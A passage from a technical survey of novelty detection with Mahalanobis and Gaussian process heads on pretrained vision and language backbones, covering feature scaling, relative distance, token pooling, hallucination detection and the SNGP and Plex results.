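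If high-dimensional features were Gaussian, the vectors of one class would all have nearly the same length. The ViT's vectors came close to this, but SwinV2-B's varied much more in length, both within and between classes. The Mahalanobis score largely followed length, so long vectors received high novelty scores and short ones low scores, whether or not the image was novel. Detection improved when Müller and Hein lengthened the vectors of novel images and got worse when they shortened them. This may explain why Mahalanobis heads sometimes fail to flag an entirely black image as novel, since it activates the network only weakly and so produces a short vector.

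Suppose class A has vectors of length 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and class B has vectors of length 30 with a standard deviation of 3. With equal class sizes, the shared variance is 5. A novel input that lies 4 units from the mean of A, at right angles to it, has a squared distance of 16/5 = 3.2. An ordinary image of class B, 6 units from the mean of B, has a squared distance of 36/5 = 7.2, so it looks more novel than the novel input. After scaling to unit length, both classes have a standard deviation of about 0.1 in that direction. The squared distances become roughly 14 for the novel input and 4 for the ordinary image, which ranks them correctly.

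Müller and Hein also measured how much each class's variance in a random direction differs from the shared variance. For SwinV2-B, the average squared difference was 0.26, or a typical mismatch of about 51%. Unit-length scaling reduced it to 0.12, or about 35%. For the AugReg ViT, it was 0.05 with or without scaling. They report that the scaling consistently improved detection across 44 ImageNet models.

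Janiak and colleagues found clear exceptions in both ViTs pretrained on ImageNet-21k, where scaling features to unit length raised the FPR95 by about three points. Both backbones were also trained with AugReg, so their feature lengths probably already fitted the Gaussian model fairly well. If so, scaling had little to correct, but it removed any evidence of novelty in the lengths.

Their own method makes the amount of scaling adjustable:

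φ_β(z) = z / ||z||^β.

Dividing z by ||z||^β keeps its direction and changes its length to ||z||^{1−β}. With β = 0, z is unchanged, and with β = 1 every vector has length 1. With β = 0.5, lengths of 25 and 100 become 5 and 10, so the longer vector is twice as long as the shorter one instead of four times. A negative β exaggerates differences in length. The best value of β varied widely with both the backbone and the novel dataset.

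### Which directions detect novel images

The Mahalanobis distance is a sum with one term per direction, so researchers can test which directions separate novel inputs from familiar ones. Kamoi and Kobayashi's network detected house numbers mainly through directions of small variance. Ren and colleagues found the opposite for a near shift. They trained a network from scratch on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as the novel set. Novel images had larger average distances only in the 120 directions with the most variance. The terms for the remaining directions were similar for familiar and novel images and made up a large part of the total, which obscured the difference. The relative distance almost cancelled these terms, which raised the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.81.

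The effect also appeared in artificial Gaussian data in which only the first feature distinguished the familiar classes from the novel one. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.83, while the relative distance separated the familiar classes from the novel one perfectly.

The two findings are compatible. A new kind of object is likely to differ from known objects in the features that distinguish known objects from each other, and those features have high variance. A house number also differs from a photograph of an animal in many other ways, including some the classifier never needed.

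Janiak and colleagues repeated this analysis on large pretrained backbones. For each direction i, they computed

S_i = (average of a_i over novel images − average of a_i over familiar images) / λ_i,

where a_i is the squared shift from the selected class mean and λ_i is the variance within classes. They then recomputed the FPR95 with only the strongest K directions, or only the weakest K. Some backbones came close to their best result with a few strong directions, while others needed most of the spectrum. A ViT trained only on ImageNet-21k did best with mainly the weaker directions.

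Large values of S_i did not guarantee good detection. BEiT v2 had greater separation in many directions after final training on ImageNet than on ImageNet-21k, but it detected novel images no better. A difference between averages is useful only if it is large relative to the spread of the scores.

Weak directions may also be mostly noise. In *ReMaD*, Bolluyt and Comaniciu (2026) argue that this is common when a frozen general-purpose backbone processes a narrow dataset. The dataset uses only part of the feature space, so the variance elsewhere is close to zero, and dividing by it amplifies noise. They keep only enough directions to cover 99% of the within-class variance, or 95% if the variance falls off slowly.

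On frozen SigLIP 2 features with ImageNet as the familiar set, discarding weak directions raised AUROC from 0.86 to 0.91 for far shifts and from 0.71 to 0.74 for near shifts. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, the near-shift gains were below 0.01 for all three backbones tested. On CLIP with CIFAR-100, AUROC for far shifts fell slightly. Discarding weak directions helps only if they contain more noise than evidence, and a user without novel examples cannot directly check whether they do.

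The same experiments give good evidence that frozen features can support a density head on subjects outside the backbone's usual domain. Bolluyt and Comaniciu tested three backbones on MIDOG, a dataset with three types of image from breast cancer tissue. Matching images with class names through the text encoders gave an accuracy of only 22% to 32%, while assigning each image to the nearest class mean by their reduced distance was 81% to 84% accurate. For near shifts on CLIP's features, the plain Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.60 for Euclidean distance.

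### Relative distance without ImageNet tuning

On average, the relative distance helps little on backbones tuned on ImageNet but helps a lot on several others. These figures from Janiak and colleagues are again FPR95 in percent, averaged over the five novel sets.

| Backbone | Last stage of training | Mahalanobis | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k labels | 53.2 | 39.8 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet labels | 35.7 | 37.6 |
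| EVA-02-B | ImageNet-21k labels | 56.5 | 36.7 |
| EVA-02-B | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet labels | 40.8 | 40.3 |
| BEiT v2-B | ImageNet-21k labels | 43.6 | 33.1 |
| DINOv2-B | no labels | 33.8 | 41.4 |

A backbone trained on 21,000 classes has many features that do not help separate the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. These features vary about as much within a class as across the whole dataset, so they add noise to the Mahalanobis distance but nearly cancel in the relative Mahalanobis distance. Ren and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning removes many of these features, so the relative distance has less noise to cancel.

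Their results with CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 fit this explanation. On frozen backbones, the relative distance raised the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.80 for a ViT and from 0.71 to 0.82 for CLIP. After the ViT was fine-tuned, the relative distance was slightly worse than the plain distance, at 0.93 against 0.94. Their BiT figures are less useful because the paper prints the same pair of values before and after fine-tuning, which looks like a copying error.

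DINOv2 shows that a lack of tuning is not a sufficient reason to use the relative distance. The paper does not isolate the cause, but DINOv2 may represent much of the novelty in directions that the ImageNet classes share, like the second feature in the example with two classes. Results for the tuned ViT-L also suggest a similar drawback. The relative distance lowered its FPR95 from 32.2% to 27.2% on NINCO but raised it from 20.5% to 29.9% on a set of textures. Textures differ from photographs of objects in many ways that don't help tell one object from another.

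### Distances to the other classes

The nearest class distance also ignores how far the input is from the other classes. *MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) shows that these other distances provide additional evidence of whether an input is novel. Late in training, a classifier's features tend towards neural collapse, in which each class contracts around its mean and the class means become equally far apart. A familiar image is then close to one mean and about equally far from the others. With four classes, its distances might be 1, 20, 20 and 20, with a variance of 68. A novel image might have distances of 10, 12, 12 and 14, with a variance of 2.

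One method fits a Mahalanobis head to unit-length features and subtracts a multiple of the head's variance from the novelty score. This reduced the average FPR95 across three ImageNet classifiers from 47.4% to 44.7%. The variance is only useful alongside the nearest distance, since it had an AUROC of 0.60 on its own.

The gain depended on the number of features. For 1,000 class means to be equally far apart, the feature space needs at least 999 dimensions. ResNet-50 has 2,048 and Swin-B has 1,024, and both gained about 0.012 in AUROC. ViT-B has only 768 and gained 0.003. Kim and Yoon also tuned the weight of the variance term on a validation set that included novel images, which a user may not have. On ResNet-50, a version without this setting did about as well.

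### Predicting performance from familiar data

To help users choose a backbone, Janiak and colleagues propose a way to predict whether a Mahalanobis head will work on it. Their predictor is the product of two measurements and needs only familiar images.

Local intrinsic dimension, m, is the number of directions in which the features vary around a typical point. If r_j is the distance to the j-th nearest neighbour, the estimate is

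m = −1 / [ (1/k) Σ_j log(r_j / r_k) ],

with the sum running over the k nearest neighbours. In a space of m dimensions, the number of neighbours within a radius r grows as r^m, so doubling the radius of a search multiplies the neighbours by 4 on a flat surface and by 8 in a solid. Janiak and colleagues use k = 50 and average over the dataset.

The other measurement, s, is the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the within-class variances, sorted from largest to smallest. A slope of −0.01 over 768 directions means the last variance is about 2,100 times smaller than the first. Across backbones, a lower m·|s| was associated with a lower FPR95 for the plain, marginal and relative distances.

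They explain the role of the slope by splitting the squared distance into two factors:

MD(z) = ||δ||² · Σ_i p_i / λ_i.

Here δ is the shift from the class mean, and p_i is the share of δ's squared length along direction i. If the variances are very uneven, familiar images with equally long shifts can receive very different scores, which makes novel images harder to detect.

To test this account, Janiak and colleagues varied β and tried to predict how much the logarithm of the familiar scores would vary. They fitted three coefficients separately for each backbone, using m, the slope and a measure of how far the spectrum departs from a straight line. The median rank correlation between predicted and measured variation was only about 0.54, so the explanation is at best incomplete.

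Janiak and colleagues also use m·|s| to choose β without novel images. They compute the product for a range of β values and select the interior value where the product is furthest from the average of its two endpoint values. The product is usually at a maximum there, although across backbones a low product went with better detection. They acknowledge that a correlation across backbones may not hold when β changes within one backbone. On average, the rule did slightly better than leaving the feature lengths unchanged or setting them all to 1. But on a large EVA-02 backbone outside the group of twelve, it raised the FPR95 from 37.0% for unscaled features to 40.2%.

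## Density heads on pretrained language features

An image backbone usually gives a density head one feature vector per image. A language backbone produces a vector for every token at every layer, so a text of 100 tokens in a model with 32 layers has 3,200 vectors. To measure how far a text lies from the training data, a user must choose a layer, a way to turn many token vectors into one score, and a set of reference texts. A poor choice can make the score useless, whichever distance the head computes.

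### Layers, tokens and reference sets

In *How is BERT surprised?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021) compared layers by fitting one Gaussian to the token vectors at each layer of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, using 1,000 sentences of ordinary English from the British National Corpus. They scored a sentence by summing its tokens' negative log-likelihoods, which rise with the squared Mahalanobis distance. They then checked whether the less acceptable of two nearly identical sentences scored higher. For example, "These casseroles disgusts Kayla" should score higher than "These casseroles disgust Kayla".

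The best of the 12 layers was the 9th in BERT, the 11th in RoBERTa and the 6th in XLNet. RoBERTa's best layer ranked 83.0% of pairs correctly. All three models did much worse at the last layer, probably because pretraining specializes it for predicting words. In the lower layers, the score mostly followed how rare the words were. Wrong word forms raised RoBERTa's score from the third or fourth layer onward, but most mismatches of meaning, such as a house eating a sandwich, raised it only from about the ninth. The choice of layer therefore also affects which kind of novelty a head can detect.

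The most common way to combine tokens is mean pooling, which averages their vectors into one. A user can also take only the last token's vector, or score every token and combine the scores. Summing the scores worked for Li and colleagues because the two sentences in a pair have almost the same length. A sum is misleading when texts differ in length, because with 768 features each familiar token adds about 768 to the total squared distance, so 20 familiar tokens score twice as high as 10. Using the highest token score instead of the sum lowered RoBERTa's accuracy to 77.3%.

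A classifier's reference set is its training inputs. For a model that writes text, the reference set can be the prompts, the answers or both. Distance from known prompts measures how unusual a request is, and distance from known answers measures how unusual the output is.

### Intent classification with fine-tuned RoBERTa

Classification is the simplest case, since it has labelled classes and no generated text. In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned several pretrained models to recognize the intents of dialogue system users. They used three datasets. CLINC150 has 150 intents, plus requests that fit none of them. ROSTD has 12 intents, and its novel utterances are mostly vague, subjective or emotional. SNIPS has seven intents, some of which they held out as novel. The results below are for RoBERTa,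 averaged over ten runs.

| Dataset | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, Mahalanobis | FPR95, softmax | FPR95, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 0.971 | 0.984 | 12.5% | 7.3% |
| ROSTD | 0.993 | 0.998 | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| SNIPS | 0.953 | 0.976 | 18.2% | 11.2% |

The distance does not help on every backbone. On a convolutional network trained on these tasks, it lowered the AUROC on SNIPS from 0.937 to 0.871.

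Fine-tuning gave RoBERTa's features a very regular shape. The 150 class centres of CLINC150 had an average length of 19.75 with a standard deviation of 0.23, so they lay almost on a sphere. Podolskiy and colleagues put the deviation below 2% of the radius, although their figures for SNIPS give 3.4%. The centres were also nearly at right angles to each other, and a typical utterance had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with its own centre. Familiar utterances therefore varied very little outside the small subspace that contains the centres.

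Podolskiy and colleagues split the squared Mahalanobis distance into one term per principal direction, ordered by decreasing variance. In the fine-tuned RoBERTa, the terms after the 150th separated novel utterances from familiar ones. These terms did not clearly separate the two groups in RoBERTa before fine-tuning or in the convolutional network.

Suppose familiar utterances have a variance of 1 along 149 directions and 0.0001 along 619 others. A novel utterance is typical along the first group but deviates from the mean by twice the typical amount along the second. For a familiar utterance, the squared Euclidean distance from the mean is about 149, with a standard deviation of 17, and the novel utterance's larger deviations add only about 0.2. The squared Mahalanobis distance, which divides each squared deviation by the variance in that direction, rises from about 768 to 2,625, or 47 standard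 deviations. In the experiments, every version of the Mahalanobis distance beat Euclidean distance by a wide margin.

On CLINC150, the top errors came from labelling mistakes, such as a request for today's weather forecast marked as novel even though the dataset has a weather intent. Other errors involved requests with similar meanings. For example, the detector wrongly accepted a request to read a text message, which is similar to the dataset's intent for sending one.

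### Relative distance in summarization and translation

Summaries and translations have no class labels, so a head has to treat the training texts as one cloud. Podolskiy and colleagues found that ignoring the labels made little difference on their tasks. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, applied this approach to models with an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. They averaged the encoder's last-layer vectors into an input embedding z, and the decoder's into an output embedding. The input score is

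RMD(z) = MD(z; μ, Σ) − MD(z; μ₀, Σ₀),

where μ and Σ come from the task's training inputs, and μ₀ and Σ₀ from a broad background corpus. This differs from the relative distance for images, whose background is the task's own training set. A negative score means that the text fits the task better than it fits the background. The output score works the same way, with the task's human-written outputs as one reference set and the model's own outputs on background texts as the other.

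For summarization, they fine-tuned the pretrained model PEGASUS on XSum, a set of BBC news articles with one-sentence summaries. They used C4, a large collection of web text, as the background data. The table gives AUROCs.

| Score | CNN/Daily Mail (news) | Newsroom (news) | Reddit stories | SAMSum (chats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.851 |
| Input, Mahalanobis | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.995 |
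| Input, relative | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Output, Mahalanobis | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.985 |
| Output, relative | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per output token, so it measures how predictable the summary was to the model. If every token had a probability of 0.9, the perplexity would be 1.11, no matter how strange the article was. A common failure on CNN articles was the summary "All images are copyrighted". A stock phrase like this can be easy to predict, which may help explain why CNN and Daily Mail articles looked more familiar than BBC articles when measured by perplexity.

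A simple classifier trained to distinguish BBC articles from C4 texts detected CNN and Daily Mail articles even better than the relative distance did, with an AUROC of 0.997 on input embeddings. But its scores for other news and for chats largely overlapped. The relative distance placed other news between BBC articles and chats, which is more useful for accepting mild shifts and rejecting severe ones.

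The translation model was a small transformer trained on English and French sentence pairs without broad pretraining, so its results are weaker evidence about pretrained features. The relative distance on inputs had AUROCs from 0.80 to 0.97 on eight of nine test sets, but only 0.39 on legal texts. These texts share many words with the training data, and the model translated them well. The AUROC may therefore be low because this test set was not very different from the training data.

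Detecting a shift also differs from predicting output quality. Ren and colleagues asked people to rate 400 summaries and measured rank agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Among BBC articles alone, perplexity agreed weakly with the ratings (0.256) and the relative output distance hardly agreed (0.053). When they pooled all four datasets, the distance agreed better than perplexity (0.385 against 0.300), and adding the two scores' percentile ranks raised the agreement to 0.415. Distance mainly identified the datasets on which the model did badly, and perplexity helped to rank familiar articles.

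### How averaging can merge different texts

Mean pooling can collapse two texts to nearly the same feature vector even if the backbone keeps them apart. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber et al., 2026) gives an example with two tokens per text and two features per token. Familiar texts have tokens near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), while novel texts have tokens near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). No familiar token lies near a novel one, yet both kinds of text average to about (0, 0). A head that receives only the average cannot distinguish them, whichever distance it uses.

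Their remedy, attention pooling, starts from the Mahalanobis distance written as a sum over directions w_j:

MD(z̄) = Σ_j (w_j·z̄ − w_j·μ)².

It then replaces each plain average with a weighted one. The weight of token s for direction j is

e^{β w_j·z_s} / Σ_r e^{β w_j·z_r},

so tokens that point along w_j count more. The method pools the tokens of the whole training set in the same way to get a reference value for each direction. With β = 0, all the weights are equal, and with as many directions as features, the result is the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

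In the example, take the direction (1, 1) and β = 1. The two familiar tokens have products of 2 and −2 with this direction and weights of 0.982 and 0.018, so their weighted average is 1.93. Both novel tokens have a product of 0, so their weighted average is 0, and the two kinds of text are now 1.93 apart.

The attention pooling method of Hofmann and colleagues learns its directions from familiar texts alone by making their distances small, while a second term in the loss keeps the directions from shrinking to zero. The backbone stays frozen. On inputs to PEGASUS, with XSum as the familiar set, attention pooling had a mean FPR95 of 4.7% over four novel sets, compared with 39.7% for the Mahalanobis distance, 60.6% for a nearest-neighbour score and 27.8% for Deep SVDD, which trains a network to map familiar inputs close to one point. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, its FPR95 was 12.9%, compared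 with 92.2% for the Mahalanobis distance. The method has about as many parameters as the covariance matrix, so the gain did not depend on a larger head.

The improvement in translation was much smaller. On inputs, the average FPR95 fell from 80.5% with the Mahalanobis distance to 75.3%, so most novel sentences still went undetected. Averaging may lose less information in a single sentence than in a whole article, which would leave less for better pooling to recover.

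These results also depend heavily on the set-up. Hofmann and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.63 for the output Mahalanobis distance on CNN and Daily Mail articles, compared with 0.94 for Ren and colleagues. Hofmann's group appears to have used the model's own summaries as the reference set instead of human-written ones, which could explain the gap. In translation, they measured an AUROC of 0.91 for perplexity on information technology texts, compared with 0.34 in Ren and colleagues' earlier study. Each group trained its own translation model, one for 100,000 steps and the other for 2 million, so perplexity may be a better detector in general than the earlier results suggest.

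Hofmann and colleagues also tested the method on Pythia-160M, a small decoder-only model. They note that applying it to large language models is harder, because the training data are often secret and so broad that it is unclear which prompts should count as novel.

### Token-level scores for large language models

A user can avoid the problem by choosing a narrower reference set, such as good answers to one kind of question. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025) does this with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B to find bad answers rather than unfamiliar prompts.

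1. Generate answers to the training prompts and keep those that a quality measure rates as good enough.
2. Fit a mean and covariance matrix to the kept answers' token vectors at every layer.
3. For a new answer, compute each token's Mahalanobis distance at every layer and average the distances over the tokens.
4. Use a linear regression, trained on answers of known quality, to combine the layers' scores into one.

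Measuring each token's distance and then averaging gives a different result from averaging the tokens first and measuring the distance of that average. In the example with two features, suppose each token has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Familiar tokens vary widely along the diagonal through (1, 1) and (−1, −1), but their variance across it is only 0.01. A novel token near (−1, 1) therefore has a squared distance of about 200, compared with about 2 for a familiar one.

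Vazhentsev and colleagues measured success with the prediction rejection ratio, which tracks the average quality of the remaining answers as the system rejects the most uncertain ones first. The ratio is scaled so that random rejection scores 0 and perfect rejection scores 1. Distances computed on mean-pooled vectors scored close to zero or below on most datasets, at any layer. Token-level distances did better almost everywhere, usually in the middle layers.

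The table compares three scores on Llama 3.1 8B: the probability of the whole answer, the regression on relative token distances, and a regression that uses both.

| Task | Probability | Token distances | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.405 | 0.504 | 0.816 |
| GSM8k (school mathematics) | 0.380 | 0.606 | 0.642 |
| MedQUAD (long medical answers) | 0.356 | 0.559 | 0.575 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.277 | 0.251 | 0.353 |
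| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 0.450 | 0.324 | 0.419 |
| TriviaQA (short factual answers) | 0.687 | 0.394 | 0.702 |

Token distances were clearly better than probability on mathematics and long medical answers but much worse on trivia, where combining the two was only slightly better than using probability alone. The combined score adds 5% to 8% to the model's running time, whereas methods that sample several answers add at least 315%.

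This score no longer measures only novelty, because it uses the quality of past answers both to choose the reference tokens and to train the regression. Taking reference tokens only from good answers improved the ratio by 0.2 to 0.3 on MedQUAD and TruthfulQA. The regression also transfers imperfectly to new tasks. When Vazhentsev and colleagues trained it on all the datasets except the one under test, the combined score on TruthfulQA fell from 0.353 to 0.122, well below probability alone. A different way of combining the two scores did better, at 0.283. They did not test models larger than 9 billion parameters.

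Some newer methods rely even more on known errors. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) computes two Mahalanobis distances for each token that Gemma-3-4B-Instruct generates, one from tokens in correct answers and one from tokens in incorrect answers. *Hallucination as an Anomaly* (2026) trains a density model on the last token's final-layer vector and pushes known false answers into regions of low density. Low density for false answers after such training does not show that pretraining had already placed them far from true ones. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes heads closer to the original approach, fit separately for each task on mean-pooled decoder vectors.

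### Unfamiliar prompts and false answers

A density head may not flag a false statement if its words and their order are familiar. Li and colleagues compared grammatical but implausible sentences, such as "Prosecutors accuse sheriffs of committing a crime", with versions that replaced one word with a more likely one, here "defendants". The density score on RoBERTa's features picked out the implausible sentence 48.5% of the time, which is no better than guessing. When they instead hid the word and compared the probabilities RoBERTa gave the two candidates, the plausible word had the higher probability 93.9% of the time.

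In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) found a similar limit for factual errors. They gave 12,293 prompts, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of", to LLaMA-3-8B and sorted its wrong answers into two groups. In the first, the answer comes from a strong but misleading association with the subject, such as "Chicago" for Obama, whose name often appears near that city's. In the second, the model has little information about the subject and gives a generic answer, such as "Portland" for an obscure person.

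An error counted as associated with the subject if stopping the last token from attending to the subject's name changed the model's predictions more than it did on average for correct answers. This gave 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing each group from correct answers.

| Evidence used | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
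| Last token's vector | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Subject's vector | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Subject's popularity | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The first three rows come from classifiers trained on labelled correct and incorrect answers, not from density heads. A density head has no examples of errors, so it is unlikely to succeed where these classifiers fail. Results for Mistral-7B were similar, with 0.63 and 0.92 for the last token's vector. The sorting rule explains part of the contrast, because it classes errors as associated when they depend on the subject as strongly as correct answers do. However, tests that changed the subject's and last token's vectors, which the sorting did not use, also affected correct answers and associated errors in much the same way.

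Associated errors are most common for well-known subjects. In the most popular group, measured by Wikipedia page views, 52% of answers were correct, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. In the least popular group, 94% of answers were unassociated errors. Even for famous subjects, most errors were the unassociated kind, which is easier to detect. The study covers only short factual completions.

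A density head can still assign low uncertainty to unassociated errors, because their last-token vectors lie close together. At layer 25, the average cosine similarity was about 0.5 among these errors and about 0.2 among correct answers. The unassociated errors also made up 60% of all answers. If the head is fitted to all the model's answers, its densest region could therefore lie among these errors, and a new error of this kind could be scored as familiar. Fitting the head only to correct answers reduces this risk, which may partly explain why that selection helped Vazhentsev and colleagues so much.

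## Gaussian process heads on pretrained backbones

A density head only scores novelty, so a user still needs a separate classifier to make predictions. A Gaussian process (GP) head gives both a prediction and a variance that should be high where training features are sparse. SNGP combines such a head with spectral normalization, which limits how much each hidden layer can stretch distances. On a pretrained backbone, the head might work without spectral normalization if pretraining has already arranged the features well.

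### Variance around one training point

A GP treats the function to be learned as random, and its kernel gives the correlation between the function's values at two inputs. For the radial kernel with length-scale ℓ, this is k = exp(−d²/(2ℓ²)) at distance d. Suppose the function has a variance of 1 everywhere before training. After a single observation at the feature vector h₁, with noise variance 0.1, the variance at another vector h is

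v(h) = 1 − k(h, h₁)² / (1 + 0.1).

| Distance from h₁, in length-scales | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The prediction also returns to its prior mean of zero as the distance grows. Other kernels behave similarly. The Matérn-5/2 kernel, which *Large language models as uncertainty-calibrated optimizers for experimental discovery* (2025) describes as a common choice, has a correlation of 0.028 at three length-scales, compared with 0.011 for the radial kernel, so its variance is also almost 1.

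If the backbone maps a novel input onto h₁, the distance is zero and the variance stays at 0.09. More training data at h₁ makes this worse, because 100 training inputs there would reduce the novel input's variance to 0.1/100.1, or about 0.001.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with two interlocking crescents of training points and a separate group of novel points. A small network with a GP head but no spectral normalization gave high confidence far from the crescents, especially near the novel points, because its hidden layers had mapped those points close to the training data. A network with spectral normalization but an ordinary output layer also gave high confidence away from the data, and only the network with both spectral normalization and a GP head gave low confidence there.

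### The random-feature layer in SNGP

An exact GP needs a matrix with one row and one column per training input. For the 1.28 million images of ImageNet, that is about 1.6 trillion entries. SNGP replaces the kernel with D random features, so the matrix has only D² entries, or about a million for D = 1,024. The layer works as follows:

1. Draw a random matrix W, whose entries have mean 0 and variance 1/ℓ², and random phases b between 0 and 2π. Keep both fixed. For a feature vector h, compute φ(h) = √(2/D) · cos(Wh + b).
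2. Compute the logit of each class as φ(h)·β, and train the weights β as in an ordinary output layer.
3. After training, compute the precision matrix Λ = I + Σ p(1−p)φφᵀ over the training inputs, where p is the predicted probability of the class.
4. For a new input, compute the variance v = φᵀΛ⁻¹φ.
5. Divide the logit by √(1 + πv/8) before computing probabilities.

The first step works because φ(h)·φ(h') is approximately the radial kernel. When h and h' are far apart, the typical error is about 1/√D, where D is the number of features, or about 0.03 for 1,024 features.

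The precision matrix comes from a Laplace approximation, which replaces the distribution of the weights with a Gaussian that has the same peak and the same curvature there. In the one-point example, an observation with a noise variance of 0.1 adds 10 to the precision, so the variance at the point is 1/(1 + 10) ≈ 0.09. A classification label adds p(1−p), which is at most 0.25, so it takes at least 40 labels at the same point to bring the variance that low.

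The weights cause a problem when a network fits its training data almost perfectly. With p = 0.9999, each image has a weight of only 0.0001. A thousand such images at one point reduce the variance from 1 to only 0.91, so familiar inputs look almost as uncertain as novel ones. If each image instead has a weight of 1, the variance falls to 0.001.

The last step has a modest effect. In a two-class problem, a logit of 4 gives a confidence of 0.982, and a variance of 1 lowers that confidence only to 0.967. The change in the logit itself can matter more. Far from the training data, φ(h) is nearly orthogonal to the φ vectors of the training inputs. The trained weights are roughly a weighted sum of those vectors, so the logit moves towards zero and the predicted probabilities towards uniform. A GP head can therefore lower softmax confidence for distant inputs even without using its variance.

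An exact GP's variance returns to its starting value far from the data, but with a finite number of random features it may not. The approximate layer has only D directions, and the training data can occupy nearly all of them. Suppose the 1,000 classes of ImageNet form tight clusters that are far apart, and each training image has a weight of 1. The clusters then occupy 1,000 of the layer's 1,024 directions. On average, only 2% of a distant input's squared length lies outside those directions, so its variance is a few hundredths instead of 1. This is still higher than the variance of a familiar input, which is below 0.001, but the correction in step 5 has almost no effect on either input.

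### Length-scale and feature scaling

A GP head also depends on the ratio between the length-scale and the typical distance between feature vectors. With 768 independent features, each with variance 1, two familiar inputs are about 39 apart. The table gives the kernel value at that distance and at twice it, where a novel input might lie.

| Length-scale | Typical familiar pair | Twice as far |
|---|---|---|
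| 4 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 40 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| 400 | 0.995 | 0.98 |

A length-scale of 4 makes familiar test inputs look as novel as any others, while one of 400 makes all inputs look familiar. Only the middle value clearly separates the two distances.

Multiplying all features by ten has the same effect as dividing the length-scale by ten, so a length-scale that works on one backbone can fail on another with longer feature vectors. Fine-tuning can adjust the size of the features to suit a fixed length-scale, but if the backbone is frozen, the user has to match the two. Normalizing each feature vector makes this easier but discards any information about novelty in the vector's length. Using one length-scale for all features also works badly if an outlier dimension dominates the distance.

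A standard way to choose the length-scale is to maximize the marginal likelihood, the probability that the GP assigns to the training labels y before it has learned from them. With a mean of zero, its logarithm is

log p(y) = −½ ( yᵀK⁻¹y + log|K| + n log 2π ),

where K is the matrix of kernel values between the n training inputs, with the noise variance added along its diagonal. The first term penalizes a poor fit to the labels, and the second penalizes a kernel so flexible that it could have fitted almost any labels.

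Neither term measures whether the GP's variance will rise on a novel input. In the earlier toy problem with two measurements, the label depended only on x₁. If each measurement has its own length-scale, maximising the marginal likelihood makes the one for x₂ very long. The kernel then removes most of the difference that the features preserved between (1, 1000) and (1, 0), so the GP gives both inputs almost the same variance.

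### GP heads in Plex

*Plex* (Tran, Liu and colleagues, 2022) tested GP heads on pretrained transformers as part of a wider study of reliability, which covered 40 datasets and ten types of task, including detecting new classes, deferring uncertain predictions and learning from a few examples. The backbones were small by current standards. They were vision transformers (ViTs) with 22 to 325 million parameters and T5 language models, which generate text from input text, with 77 to 880 million.

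The study combined three changes to the networks. BatchEnsemble imitates a group of separately trained networks at little extra cost. Its members share one weight matrix W₀, and member i multiplies it, entry by entry, by a simple matrix built from two vectors:

W_i = W₀ ∘ (r_i s_iᵀ).

For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, each additional member needs 2,000 new numbers instead of a million. The other two changes, the GP head and a heteroscedastic head, replace the output layer. The heteroscedastic head models aleatoric uncertainty by learning how noisy the labels are for each input.

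Tran and colleagues did not apply spectral normalization to the backbones. In an appendix, they write that the GP head alone was sufficient because the pretrained features already reflected semantic distance. This is the simplest form of the main hypothesis about pretraining, but their results cannot test it because none of the models they compare has spectral normalization. Their formula for the precision matrix is I + ΦᵀΦ, where the rows of Φ are the φ vectors of the training inputs. This gives every training input a weight of 1 instead of p(1−p), which avoids the near-zero weights that near-perfect predictions would produce.

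A GP head on BatchEnsemble had the best average rank across 54 language measures, and a heteroscedastic head on BatchEnsemble had the best across 139 vision measures. Tran and colleagues named these combinations T5-Plex and ViT-Plex.

They also tested whether the changes need to be present during pretraining. On ImageNet, a GP head added only for fine-tuning roughly matched one used throughout in accuracy, log-likelihood and calibration (how well confidence matches accuracy). BatchEnsemble worked better when it was also used in pretraining. A user can therefore add a GP head to an existing backbone with little loss, at least on these measures.

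### Novelty detection in Plex

The overall ranks combine many kinds of task, so they are a poor measure of novelty detection. The table gives AUROCs for the largest vision backbone, which was pretrained on JFT, Google's private collection of labelled web images. The familiar dataset comes first in each column heading. SVHN contains house numbers, and Places365 contains scenes.

| Head | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 / SVHN | CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | ImageNet / Places365 |
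|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.996 | 0.986 | 0.932 | 0.929 | 0.828 |
| GP, fine-tuning only | 0.997 | 0.986 | 0.931 | 0.927 | 0.824 |
| GP throughout | 0.995 | 0.981 | 0.938 | 0.927 | 0.828 |
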